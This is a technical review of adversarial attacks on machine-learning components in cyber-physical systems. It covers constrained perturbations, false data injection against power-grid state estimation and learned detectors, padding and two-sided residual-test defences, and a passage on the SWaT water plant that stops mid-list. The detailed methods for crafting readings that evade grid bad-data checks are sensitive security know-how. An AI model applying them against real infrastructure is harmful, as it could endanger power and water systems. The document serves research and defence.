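# Adversarial attacks on machine learning in cyber-physical systems under physical constraints

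## How physical constraints change an adversarial attack

A cyber-physical system is a physical process together with the sensors, computers, networks and actuators that monitor and control it. Examples include power grids, water works, insulin pumps and cars with driver assistance. Each runs on a control loop in which sensors measure the process, a controller decides how to respond, and actuators such as valves, motors or brakes change the process, which the sensors then measure again. Many of these loops now contain models trained on data, and an attacker can make such a model give a wrong output by deliberately altering its input. In the best-known example, the attacker adjusts a few pixels in a photograph, and the change can be too slight for a person to notice.

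An attacker targeting a plant or a vehicle has less freedom than one editing a photograph. Electrical and hydraulic laws tie sensor readings to one another, most of the sensors are out of reach, a camera records only what is physically in front of it, and the process keeps running while a computer searches for the best alteration. These constraints rule out some attacks and change what makes an attack effective, so applying practices from image research can give misleading results about how safe a system is.

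### Where the learned components sit

*ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) divides a cyber-physical system into sensors, actuators, a communication network and a control centre. Readings travel over the network to the control centre. On the way, a gateway checks them against rules that experts wrote from their knowledge of the process, and discards any readings that break those rules. A learned component, meaning a trained model that sits in the control loop or monitors it, receives only the remaining readings.

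The machine learning component is usually a detector, a forecaster, a perception model or a controller. A detector raises an alarm when readings look abnormal. *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) describes a common design in which a neural network predicts the next readings from recent ones, and the alarm sounds once the accumulated gap between prediction and measurement passes a threshold. A forecaster predicts a quantity such as tomorrow's electricity demand. A perception model identifies objects such as lane lines, pedestrians and stop signs in raw camera, radar or laser data. A controller turns measurements into commands for the actuators. One model can also combine several of these roles. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists perception,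 localisation, planning and control as separate modules of a self-driving car, but it also lists end-to-end designs in which a single model turns sensor input directly into steering and braking commands.

Where a model sits in the system determines what a wrong output can do. An error in a perception model or a controller enters the control loop directly. A false forecast causes harm later, through schedules based on it. A detector doesn't control the process, so fooling it causes harm only if the attacker also disturbs the process by some other route. Researchers call this combination a concealment attack. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who alters the flow readings for a tank of sulphuric acid so that the detector raises no alarm and the tank overflows unnoticed.

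### The basic attack

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly as any input that an attacker designed to make a model err. Most of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for an altered version of an input that the model had handled correctly. The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation.

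Write x for the original input, δ for the perturbation, f for the model and y for the correct output. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model. An attacker leaves the model alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the perturbation, and ε is the largest size allowed. Zizzo and colleagues list the usual norms: the largest change to any single input value, the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the number of values changed.

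To find a good δ the attacker uses the gradient of the loss, which gives for each input value the direction and rate at which a small change raises the loss. The quickest method takes a single step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attack moves every input value up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger version that takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, moves the result back to the nearest permitted point. A universal perturbation is a single δ, computed on a sample of inputs, that also fools the model on inputs outside the sample. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that a perturbation computed against one network often fools another with a different structure and different training data, an effect called transfer.

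Transfer matters because attackers differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the target model in full and can compute its gradient, while a black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and must train a substitute model or use a general method. Wang, Ko and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their survey because they considered them unrealistic for real installations. Li and colleagues also assume a black-box attacker, since the models are usually kept in well-guarded control centres, but they point out that historical data on temperatures, traffic or river flows are often public and could be used to train a substitute. White-box experiments are still useful for showing the worst case.

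### Three meters

Attacks on images rely on assumptions so natural for photographs that papers rarely state them. Li and colleagues list them: the attacker knows the value of every pixel, can change every pixel, and faces no strict dependence among pixels. None of these holds for a plant. Its sensors are spread across many places, and an attacker may be able to compromise only a few of them, leaving the other readings both unknown and unaltered. The sensor readings also depend on one another.

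Their smallest example has three meters that measure electric current. Meter 1 sits on a line that splits into two branches, with meter 2 on one branch and meter 3 on the other. By Kirchhoff's current law, the current entering the junction must equal the current leaving it, so meter 1's reading must equal the sum of the other two. Suppose the true readings are 10, 6 and 4 amperes and the attacker wants meter 2 to show 8. If nothing else changes, the branch readings add up to 12 while meter 1 still shows 10, and the gateway rejects the readings before any learned model receives them. To avoid this, the attacker must also raise meter 1's reading to 12, lower meter 3's to 2, or change both by smaller amounts that restore the balance.

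True readings obey the law already, which simplifies the condition. The altered readings obey it exactly when the perturbations do:

δ₁ = δ₂ + δ₃

Li and colleagues prove more generally that a perturbation δ keeps the compromised sensors' readings consistent with the linear laws that bind them if and only if Φδ = 0, where Φ is the matrix of those laws. The attacker therefore needs to know how the lines connect, but not the true currents.

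An attacker who controls all three meters can choose two of the perturbations freely, and the law fixes the third. An attacker who controls only meters 2 and 3 has δ₁ = 0 and therefore δ₃ = −δ₂, so they can shift reported current from one branch to the other but cannot change the total. With a single meter, the only lawful perturbation is zero. In practice, meters are noisy and the check must tolerate a small imbalance, so even this attacker can make small changes. Li and colleagues state that a lawful perturbation always exists in practical scenarios. Their argument assumes that the compromised sensors outnumber the independent laws that bind them, which is not true for the attacker with one meter.

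The law also makes gradient steps less effective at raising the loss, because only the part of the gradient that lies in the plane δ₁ = δ₂ + δ₃ is usable. If a model's output depends only on the imbalance between feed and branches, that part is zero and no lawful perturbation affects the output. But a learned detector of that kind would only repeat the gateway's check. Operators add a learned detector to catch what simple rules miss, so its output must depend on other features of the readings, which a lawful attack can usually exploit to some extent.

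### The constrained problem

Putting the restrictions together gives a general form of the attack, in which four conditions replace the single limit on size:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to

- **physical law:** g(x + δ) ≤ b
- **access:** δᵢ = 0 for every sensor i outside the set C, with δ computed only from readings inside C
- **realisability:** x + δ = s(e) for some scene e in the set E
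- **time:** t(δ) ≤ T

The notation for the physical-law constraint comes from *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025). The function g can be any differentiable relation among the readings, linear or not, and b holds the limits. An equality such as Kirchhoff's law is written as a pair of inequalities. Unlike the other constraints, this one does not stop an attacker who controls a meter from sending a physically impossible reading. It limits the attacker only if a rule in the gateway, another detector or an alert operator would catch the violation.

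Limited access, by contrast, constrains the attacker whether or not anyone is checking the readings. C is the set of sensors that the attacker can read and alter. Zizzo and colleagues observe that the number of changed values, a somewhat arbitrary norm for images, has a concrete meaning here because it reflects how many channels the attacker has compromised. Which channels they are matters as much as how many, as the three meters show. The ConAML algorithm handles the readings outside C by substituting plausible values from old data and looking for a universal perturbation that works across all of them.

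The realisability constraint applies when the attacker cannot write to the input and has to change the physical scene instead. E is the set of scenes the attacker can create, with a sticker, a projected light or a moving object, and s(e) is what a real sensor records of scene e. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of attacks on the learned components of self-driving cars, describes a gap between the inputs an attacker can supply and the inputs that reach the model. A pixel change that works on a computer still has to correspond to an object that can exist. The same sticker also produces different pixels as the distance, angle and light change, so it has to work across a whole range of inputs. Realisability barely restricts an attacker who rewrites numbers on a plant's network, where physical law and access are the main limits. On a public road, realisability is the main limit,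 because no conservation law ties pixels together and anybody can put something in front of a camera.

The time limit T may be the sampling period, because an attack computed from the current readings must be ready before the next ones arrive. Li and colleagues put this period at 2 to 4 seconds for the traditional supervisory systems of power grids. T may also be the time left before somebody intervenes. Zizzo and colleagues add that an attacker who knows how the process will evolve can plan a whole sequence, while one who doesn't can only do the best for the next time step. They also note that choosing when to start is an advantage, since some systems are easier to compromise at certain moments. The formula treats δ as a change of value, so it misses attacks that change timing. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) presents one on industrial intrusion detectors, in which the attacker changes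 when network observations arrive but not their contents.

In experiments by Nishad and colleagues, attacks that accounted for physical constraints succeeded far more often than attacks that ignored them. An attack counted as successful only if the altered input both fooled the classifier and satisfied the constraints. On data from SWaT, a small but fully working water treatment plant built for research, ordinary PGD succeeded in 32.8% of cases, while their own method, which takes the constraints into account during the search, succeeded in 91.2%. On WADI, a water distribution testbed, the rates were 1.0% and 25.6%. The experiments favored the attacker, who had white-box knowledge and could alter every feature. They also represented the physics imprecisely, because the constraints on both plants were estimated from normal data rather than taken from the engineering drawings.

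How much physical constraints protect a system is still rather unclear. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) says that researchers have used physical structure to build better attacks, but that nobody has measured how much a strict conservation law limits what an attacker can do. Ordinary test results are not a substitute for that measurement. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier attacks on industrial detectors that a high detection rate on unaltered data is not evidence of robustness.

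### Why a small perturbation is often the wrong goal

The constrained problem deliberately omits the limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. That limit came from image research, where it is a proxy for the requirement that a person not notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that real attackers often face this requirement. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match needs to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers will tolerate a cropped picture. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what each is free to do. Some must make changes that nobody can distinguish from the original, some must only preserve the content, and some may send anything that does not look suspicious.

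An attacker on a plant is closest to this last type. Nobody compares the false reading with the true one, so the false reading only has to look like something the plant could produce. Often the error also has to be large. Li and colleagues treat the size of the injected error as a measure of the attack's success, reasoning that an error too small to affect any decision defeats the attacker's purpose even if it evades the detector. In the three-meter example, replacing the true readings of 10, 6 and 4 amperes with 12, 8 and 4 passes the balance check, while replacing them with 10.5, 6 and 4 fails it unless the tolerance is wide. A norm that favors smaller changes would therefore wrongly rank the second attack above the first.

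Some researchers still limit the size of the perturbation. Nishad and colleagues look for the smallest one that satisfies the constraints. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), which studies tabular data such as bank records, makes a reasonable case for keeping a size limit where staff check entries by hand. Another possible criterion is plausibility, which *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) explains as whether an expert in the field would find the example coherent. How much a human observer matters depends on the process. Zizzo and colleagues note that events in a power grid can happen faster than any human can react. An operator who could not respond in time hardly constrains the attacker. In slower plants, the operator's sense of what is normal is another condition to include in g, along with the physical laws.

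### From a fooled model to a harmed system

Model-level success means that the learned component gives the output the attacker wants. A system-level effect means that the attack leaves the plant, vehicle or patient in a worse state. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level failure in a car as a departure from its functional or safety requirements, so a wrong label on one camera frame does not by itself count as one.

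Several safeguards and processes affect whether an adversarial input causes physical harm. Filtering removes readings that break known rules before the model receives them, and may smooth the model's output afterwards. In a vehicle, a tracker links detections across camera frames and keeps track of an object even when it goes undetected for a few frames. Feedback brings new measurements a moment later, which may shrink or enlarge the error. Safety functions, such as a relief valve or an emergency cut-out, may act on their own sensors, independently of the learned component. A human operator may also have the time and information to step in.

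These steps can compensate for many missed detections. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested published attacks that alter stop signs so that a detector misses them. The researchers printed the signs, filmed them from a range of distances on a real road, and fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with its own tracking, planning and control. Averaged over all distances, the most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, but the simulated car still stopped correctly in all ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The attacks worked best far from the sign, where the car did not yet need to brake. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and against one of the attacks the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker registered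 it in time.

When the same team redesigned the attacks to account for the braking distance and the rest of the vehicle, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70%. The original attacks lacked a model of the system, which an attacker can supply, so the earlier result is little reassurance about the safety of cars. It does show that a success rate measured on single frames, whether high or low, is a poor guide to what happens on the road. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack on the object detector alone might hide an object in up to 98% of frames and still leave the tracker unaffected. Yet only 25.4% of the work they reviewed included any test of what the vehicle would do, and the share was 7.4% for camera object detection, the most studied component. Cost is part of the reason, since Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable test vehicle at $250,000. But in drone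 security, which also involves physical hardware, every attack in a comparable review had such a test.

Gilmer and colleagues warn that if an attacker can reach the goal more easily without causing a model error, studying adversarial examples may miss what matters for that system's security. For example, an intruder who can already send commands to a pump does not need to deceive a controller, and would use adversarial examples only to evade a detector, if there is one.

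## A power grid: false readings that obey the circuit laws

The control centre of a power grid runs a larger version of the check on the three meters. Meters across the grid report power flows, and a program called a state estimator uses them to estimate the grid's state, which consists of the voltage magnitude and phase angle at every bus (a node where lines, generators or loads meet). Operators use the estimate to compute market prices, set the output of generators and check whether the grid could survive the loss of a line. An attacker who shifts the estimate can influence all of these decisions.

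### State estimation and the residual test

The exact relation between the readings and the state is nonlinear. Many studies replace it with a linear approximation called the DC model, in which the power flowing along a line depends only on the difference between the phase angles at its two ends:

z = Hx + e

Here z holds the m readings, x the n unknown state variables and e the measurement errors. The matrix H encodes how the lines connect and what their electrical properties are. A grid has more readings than unknowns, and the surplus makes it possible to catch errors. The estimator chooses the state x̂ whose predicted readings Hx̂ come closest to the real ones, with a weight matrix W that makes accurate meters count for more:

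x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the received and predicted readings. If its length exceeds a threshold τ, which engineers set to keep false alarms rare, the estimator rejects the readings as bad data.

In the three-meter example, the state consists of the two branch currents. Meter 1 measures their sum, and meters 2 and 3 measure one each, so readings of 10, 6 and 4 amperes fit with zero residual. If meter 2 alone changes to 8, no pair of branch currents fits all three readings. With equal weights, the best fit predicts readings of 10.67, 7.33 and 3.33. Each actual reading differs from its predicted value by 0.67, and the residual has a length of about 1.15.

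### An error the test cannot see

The residual test catches false readings that contradict one another. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to construct false readings that agree. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimated state by c. They add the vector a = Hc to the readings. Because the estimator is linear, its new estimate is x̂ + c, and the new residual is

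(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

The residual stays the same however large c is. In the example, c = (2, 0) gives a = (2, 2, 0), which turns the readings 10, 6 and 4 into 12, 8 and 4.

An attacker also needs a way to recognise vectors of the form Hc without choosing c first, because the entries of a must be zero for every meter out of reach. The matrix P = H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ takes any vector to the nearest one of that form and leaves a vector alone if it already has the form. So a = Hc for some c exactly when Pa = a. Writing B = P − I, where I is the identity matrix, turns this into

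Ba = 0

The attack vector must lie in the null space of B, the set of vectors that B sends to zero. For the three meters, every row of B is a multiple of (1, −1, −1), so the condition reduces to a₁ = a₂ + a₃, which is Kirchhoff's current law again.

Liu, Ning and Reiter also proved that an attacker who controls k meters can always find a non-zero a if k > m − n. With three meters and two unknowns, any two meters are enough. This condition guarantees an attack for any set of k meters, but a well-chosen set can be smaller. For example, if every line has one meter, changing the phase angle at a single bus in the DC model affects only the lines that end there, so the attacker needs only the meters on those lines.

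The operator can make this attack impossible by securing a set of meters whose readings determine the whole state, because any a = Hc that leaves those readings unchanged must have c = 0. But securing that many meters takes a lot of equipment and labour. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, give this as part of the appeal of learned detectors, which need only software in the control centre. A learned detector can also catch false readings that pass the residual test. Readings of 12, 8 and 4 obey the circuit laws, but the branch with meter 2 may never have carried twice the current of the other at that total load. A neural network trained on normal and false readings can learn such patterns.

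### A second perturbation against the learned detector

ConAML, which Li and colleagues presented at a computer security conference in 2021, searches for readings that pass both the residual test and the learned detector. It starts from z + a, which passes the residual test but would trigger the detector, and adds a further perturbation v to make the detector label the readings normal.

The rule for v is the one that held for the three meters, and a subtraction proves it. With Φ again the matrix of the linear laws, the true readings M of the compromised meters satisfy ΦM = b for some fixed b, and the altered ones must satisfy Φ(M + v) = b as well. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

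Φv = 0

So v must lie in the null space of Φ. In the grid, Φ consists of the columns of B that belong to the compromised meters. Sums and multiples of perturbations that obey the circuit laws also obey them, so the total injection satisfies B(a + v) = Ba + Bv = 0. The search can therefore add up many small steps without violating the laws.

At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss and sets it to zero for every meter out of reach. It then solves Φv = 0, which divides the compromised readings into free variables, which the attacker may set at will, and dependent variables, which the laws then determine. Write g for the gradient, with the parts g_F for the free variables and g_D for the dependent ones, and let D be the matrix that computes the dependent changes from the free changes. The step is

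s = (g_F, D·g_F)

The algorithm keeps the gradient for the free variables, discards it for the dependent ones, and calculates the dependent values from the circuit laws. It then scales the result so that the largest change to any reading equals a fixed amount. It repeats this process until the model gives the wrong label or a set number of steps has passed.

#### Does the step raise the loss?

Li and colleagues illustrate the constraint with a two-variable problem. The loss is 2x² + 2y², the readings must satisfy 2x + y = 2, and the current point is (0.4, 1.2), where the loss is 3.2. The gradient there is (4x, 4y) = (1.6, 4.8). A step along the gradient would violate the constraint, because only multiples of (1, −2) keep 2x + y equal to 2.

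Projecting the gradient at right angles onto the permitted line gives one lawful move, (−1.6, 3.2), which raises the loss. The result of ConAML's rule depends on which variable is free. If y is free, the algorithm keeps its gradient component of 4.8 and computes a change of −2.4 for x, which also raises the loss. If x is free, it keeps 1.6 and computes −3.2 for y, which is lawful but lowers the loss. The table shows the effect of moving a tenth of the way along each direction.

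| Rule | Direction | New point | Loss (from 3.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | (−1.6, 3.2) | (0.24, 1.52) | 4.74 |
| ConAML, y free | (−2.4, 4.8) | (0.16, 1.68) | 5.70 |
| ConAML, x free | (1.6, −3.2) | (0.56, 0.88) | 2.18 |

The loss initially changes along a step at the rate g · s. For ConAML this equals ‖g_F‖² + g_D · (D·g_F). The second term can be negative and outweigh the first, as it does when x is free: 2.56 − 15.36 = −12.8. With orthogonal projection, the rate equals the squared length of the step, so it is never negative. A simple fix for ConAML would be to use g_F + Dᵀg_D for the free variables, which includes their effect on the loss through the dependent variables. When x is free, this gives a step of 1.6 − 2 × 4.8 = −8 for x and therefore 16 for y, and the loss initially increases along that step.

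ConAML chooses its free variables from the constraint matrix without using the gradient, so its steps can lower the loss instead of raising it. The search may still succeed. In the toy problem with x free, repeated small steps lower the loss to its minimum of 1.6 at x = 0.8, and further steps raise it. With a neural network, this recovery isn't guaranteed. The paper's reported success rates therefore come from a search that sometimes moves in the wrong direction, and an attacker with a better step rule might do more damage.

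#### Would projected gradient descent work?

PGD doesn't require a convex neural network, although Li and colleagues rejected it because neural networks aren't convex. Researchers routinely use it on image classifiers, which aren't convex either. Without suitable curvature, a gradient search may stop at a local peak instead of the highest one, but that is equally true of ConAML. In practice, PGD needs a permitted region that is easy to project onto. Linear equations define a flat region, and a single matrix multiplication projects a vector onto it. For an attacker who controls every meter, that matrix is P itself.

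The group's later work supports this view. In their 2021 paper on defences, Li and colleagues call the same algorithm an "iterative projection framework" and cite the paper that established PGD in adversarial machine learning. ConAML's step is a slanted projection, because it changes only the dependent variables instead of taking the shortest path to the permitted region. This is why the step can point downhill.

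### The experiment on 39 buses

Li and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated grid with 39 buses and 10 generators, a standard benchmark in power engineering. Each of the grid's 46 lines had one meter, so the detector received 46 readings. They trained the operator's detector on about 25,000 records, half of which contained false data that obeyed the circuit laws, and it classified 98.3% of records correctly. The attacker's substitute, a network with a different structure trained on a separate simulated dataset, reached 97.5%.

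The attacker controlled 10, 13 or 15 randomly chosen meters. With one bus as the reference, the DC model of this grid has 38 unknown phase angles, so m − n is 8. All three sets contain more meters than needed to guarantee that an attack that obeys the circuit laws exists. For each set, the researchers generated 1,000 false vectors and ran the attack under four assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. The table gives the share of false vectors that the detector caught.

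| What the attacker knows | 10 meters | 13 meters | 15 meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model and all readings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All readings but not the model | 21.1% | 48.9% | 30.0% |
| The model but only the compromised readings | 0% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the compromised readings | 14.4% | 4.3% | 28.1% |

The last row shows the black-box attack, the most realistic of the four. More than 70% of its false vectors still got past both the residual test and the learned detector. Knowing the model helped the attacker more than knowing the other readings.

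In the table, the attacker who knew all the readings but not the model surprisingly did worse at every size than the attacker who knew neither. This is probably because the better-informed attacker tailored the perturbation to one complete set of readings and stopped as soon as it fooled the substitute model. The less-informed attacker had to find a perturbation that worked across many plausible values of the unknown readings, and such a perturbation depends less on the details of one input. Li and colleagues later noted that building a perturbation over several cases improves its transfer to other models.

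Controlling more meters didn't always help either. In the black-box attack, the detector caught fewer false vectors with 13 compromised meters than with 10, but more with 15. Li and colleagues attribute this to the different physical constraints on each set. In principle, an additional meter can't weaken the best possible attack, since the attacker can leave it untouched. But Li and colleagues drew the three sets independently, so the larger ones need not contain the smaller ones, and the search stops at the first perturbation that works on the substitute model. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded every time at all three sizes. The results come from one random set per size, which is too few to show a trend in detection. The black-box attacker did inject more false data with each larger set, almost five times as much with 15 meters as with 10.

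The physical laws did little to prevent evasion. An attacker with full knowledge reduced detection to zero with or without the constraints. The constraints made the computation seven to eight times longer and reduced the size of the injected data by 12% to 41%. These figures give only a rough idea of how much protection the constraints offer, because the search stops once it fools the model instead of continuing until it finds the largest possible injection.

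The black-box search took 0.13 to 0.21 seconds on average, which is fast enough for the traditional sampling period of 2 to 4 seconds. Newer instruments called phasor measurement units report 10 to 60 times a second. The attack as tested would be too slow for them, although a faster computer or a more efficient search might make it fast enough.

Several features of the experiment favoured the attacker. Both training datasets came from the same simulation, with normally distributed flows, so the attacker's substitute model learned from data that resembled the operator's more closely than old public records would. The attacker also knew the linear laws that bind the compromised meters. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker could estimate these laws from enough readings, and that the tolerance for noise would allow for small errors, but they did not test an attacker who had to estimate them.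 The grid was also linear. The experiment measured whether false readings got past the detector and how large they were, but not whether the altered estimate led to a wrong price, a wrong dispatch decision or an overloaded line.

### Why defences for images fit poorly, and one that adds zeros

The group's next study used a grid with 118 buses and 186 readings, and tested the detector against an attacker who had full knowledge of it and of H. The attacker controlled 75 to 90 meters and reduced the detector's recall, the share of false vectors it catches, from 98.6% to between 0.9% and 18.9%.

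Li and colleagues first tried three defences from image research. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first, which makes it less sensitive to small changes in the input. But an attacker on the grid does not need to keep the changes small, and can continue altering the readings until the detector misses the attack. In 31 of 32 tests, the distilled detectors caught fewer than half of the attacks.

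Adversarial training, which adds attack examples to the training data, worked better. Recall rose to between 62% and 69% against an attacker with 90 meters but stayed at 15% or below against one with 75. Training took around 650 seconds instead of 10 because every training example had to satisfy the circuit laws. The extra time is minor on this benchmark, but Li and colleagues expect it to become impractical for large systems.

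Adversarial detection failed for a more fundamental reason. This defence trains an auxiliary network to recognise inputs that an attacker has modified to fool the main one. It works on images to the extent that adversarial perturbations differ from anything in a natural photograph. In the grid, the circuit laws force the attacker to keep both the ordinary false vector a and the adversarial one a + v in the null space of B. This removes a clue that the defender could have used, and the auxiliary network never learned to tell the two vectors apart.

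The defence that Li and colleagues propose adds zeros to the input. The detector accepts P values, where P is larger than the number of readings m, and for each new set of readings the software places the zeros at random before or after the block of real values. The block can therefore start at P − m + 1 different positions. The detector trains on such padded inputs and learns to recognise false data at any position, but an attacker can't know which position the next input will have. If a perturbation computed for one position failed at all the others, the detector would catch a share of

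1 − 1/(P − m + 1)

of the attacks. One zero would give 50%, and ten zeros about 91%.

In simulation, recall under attack rose sharply with the first one or two padding zeros, then more slowly. The results did not follow the formula exactly because some perturbations also worked at other positions. Accuracy on ordinary data settled at around 96%, compared with 98.9% without padding. Two years later, *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid* (Riva and Li, 2023) also reported little loss in performance on ordinary data, even with larger padding.

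The formula holds only if the attacker prepares for a single position. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could look for a perturbation that works across many positions, and ConAML already does something very similar with unknown readings. They expect this to take more effort and reduce the amount of false data, but they did not test it. Padding also allowed some of the successful attacks to inject more false data than before. Padding therefore makes this attack harder to carry out but does not firmly limit the harm, and the reported recall is weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows of it and adapts.

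### When the circuit laws are nonlinear

Real grids carry alternating current (AC), and their readings follow z = h(x) + e, where h is a nonlinear function. A false vector that leaves the residual alone must then satisfy

a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂)

Unlike Hc, this depends on the present state x̂. For example, the power lost as heat in a line is RI², where R is its resistance and I the current. If R is 1 ohm, an attacker who raises the reported current from 6 to 8 amperes must add 28 watts to the reported loss, but one who raises it from 10 to 12 must add 44. The correction for the same 2-ampere increase depends on the starting current, so no fixed null space contains all the perturbations that obey the circuit laws.

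Li and colleagues solve only a special case of this problem, in which some of the compromised readings can be written as explicit functions of the rest. The attacker perturbs the rest and then uses the functions to compute the dependent readings. The researchers suggest approximating more general laws by linear pieces but leave that to future work.

Other researchers have trained neural networks to produce plausible readings from historical data, so the attacker needs no equations. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, cite a 2021 study in which only about 55% of the generated attacks passed the residual test until a further procedure refined them. Newer methods pass the test almost every time, even on AC models with 118 buses.

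Liu, Wu and Liu tested three of these newer attacks on simulated AC grids with 14 and 118 buses, using load patterns recorded in Texas. One starts with a few readings and fills in the rest, and another compresses and reconstructs the readings. The third combines reconstruction with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce data that a second network can't distinguish from real data. The residual test caught between 1% and 5% of the attacks, about the same as its false-alarm rate on normal readings.

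The study also shows that a learned detector may cope poorly with an unfamiliar attack. The researchers trained three types of detector on false vectors of the older kind, which an attacker computes from a model of the grid. Every detector had an F₁ score of at least 0.96 on these vectors. F₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The neural network scored 0.00 in all six tests against the learned attacks, and no other detector scored above 0.69. An attacker may therefore be able to evade a detector without an adversarial perturbation by using a different generator from the one that produced the detector's training data.

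### Readings that are too clean

The readings generated by the learned attacks follow the circuit laws but lack much of the random noise of real meters. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average of the possible values given its inputs. If a meter fluctuates randomly around 6 amperes and the network can't predict the fluctuation, its best output is 6. The standard residual test doesn't detect the missing noise because it flags only residuals that are too large.

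The false readings contain much less noise than normal readings. State estimation subtracts the part of the readings explained by the grid's state, so the residual is mainly noise. Liu, Wu and Liu measure this noise with a statistic J, the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by the variance of its meter's error. For normal readings, J should average about m − n, the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. The 14-bus grid had 68 readings and 27 unknowns, so the expected average was 41, and the median J was 40.2. For the three attacks it was between 1.9 and 10.0. The contrast was even stronger on the 118-bus grid, with 354.7 for normal readings and at most 16.0 for the attacks.

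They therefore replaced the usual one-sided test with one that raises an alarm when J is unusually high or unusually low. This test needs only normal data to set its thresholds, and it caught between 89% and 99% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The researchers also tried stopping the generator's training early on two of the attacks, before its output became too clean, but this didn't prevent detection. By the time the ordinary residual test could no longer detect these attacks, the two-sided test caught at least 73% of them. Three standard anomaly detectors caught at most 6% of attacks from the same residuals, because they flag points far from normal data and these points lie too close to its centre.

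The two-sided test is less reliable when the meters' noise is correlated or not normally distributed. In those cases it caught 70% to 88% of the attacks on the smaller grid. The researchers also excluded attackers who adapt to the test, and an obvious adaptation would be to add artificial noise to the generated readings.

The two-sided test is a small addition to an existing estimator, but it has a more basic limit. It protects against attackers who replace the grid's readings with synthetic ones, as in this study, but doesn't solve the original problem of false vectors added to real readings, as in the attacks of Liu, Ning and Reiter and of ConAML. In the linear model, such a vector leaves the residual unchanged, including its natural noise. J then has the same value as it would without the attack, so neither side of the test can detect it.

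*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) presents a newer attack that combines learning with additive changes. The attack estimates from old readings how active power responds to phase angles and how reactive power responds to voltage magnitudes, then uses these relations to guide changes to the compromised readings only. The attacker therefore needs neither a complete model of the grid nor control of every meter. The study tested the attack against ten learned detectors and conventional bad-data tests on an AC model. On a score that combines evasion with the effect on the estimated state, the attack averaged 18.69%, compared with 5.61% for the best competing method. The score doesn't directly measure physical damage.

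Defenders can also check how the grid's state changes over time, which a detector that judges each set of readings separately can't do. A false state may obey every circuit law and still be unlikely to follow from the state a moment earlier. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) develops a statistical test of this kind for linear systems in general. The test compares each reported state with what the preceding ones imply and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold derived from a bound on the system's noise. It needs no examples of attacks and, unlike the learned detectors above, has proven limits on its error rates. The limit on false alarms covers attackers who act intermittently, but the limit on missed attacks applies only when the false signal has a certain minimum energy, so it doesn't cover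 an attacker who makes sufficiently small changes.

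## A water treatment plant: when the constraints are inequalities or must be learned

The attacks on the power grid had to satisfy equations that engineers already knew. In a water plant, many relations are inequalities. A pipe can't deliver more water than enters it, for example, but it may deliver less if some leaves through another branch. Other relations are undocumented, and anyone who wants to use them must estimate them from past readings.

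### The testbed and its flow relations

Much of the research on these problems uses data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), which purifies about five gallons of water a minute. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists its six stages as raw water intake, chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, dechlorination, reverse osmosis and backwash. The dataset covers 25 sensors, which measure tank levels, flows, pressures and water chemistry, and 26 actuators, such as pumps and valves. It contains 946,722 records, roughly one per second over eleven days. The plant ran normally for seven days, and researchers staged 36 attacks during the other four.

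Li and colleagues tested ConAML on the plant's seven flow meters. Write F₂, F₃ and F₄ for the flows in the second, third and fourth stages, and A, B, C and D for the four flows that meters record in the reverse osmosis stage. In steady operation the readings satisfy

- F₃ ≤ F₂
- |F₄ − A| ≤ ε₁
- |(B + C) − (A + D)| ≤ ε₂

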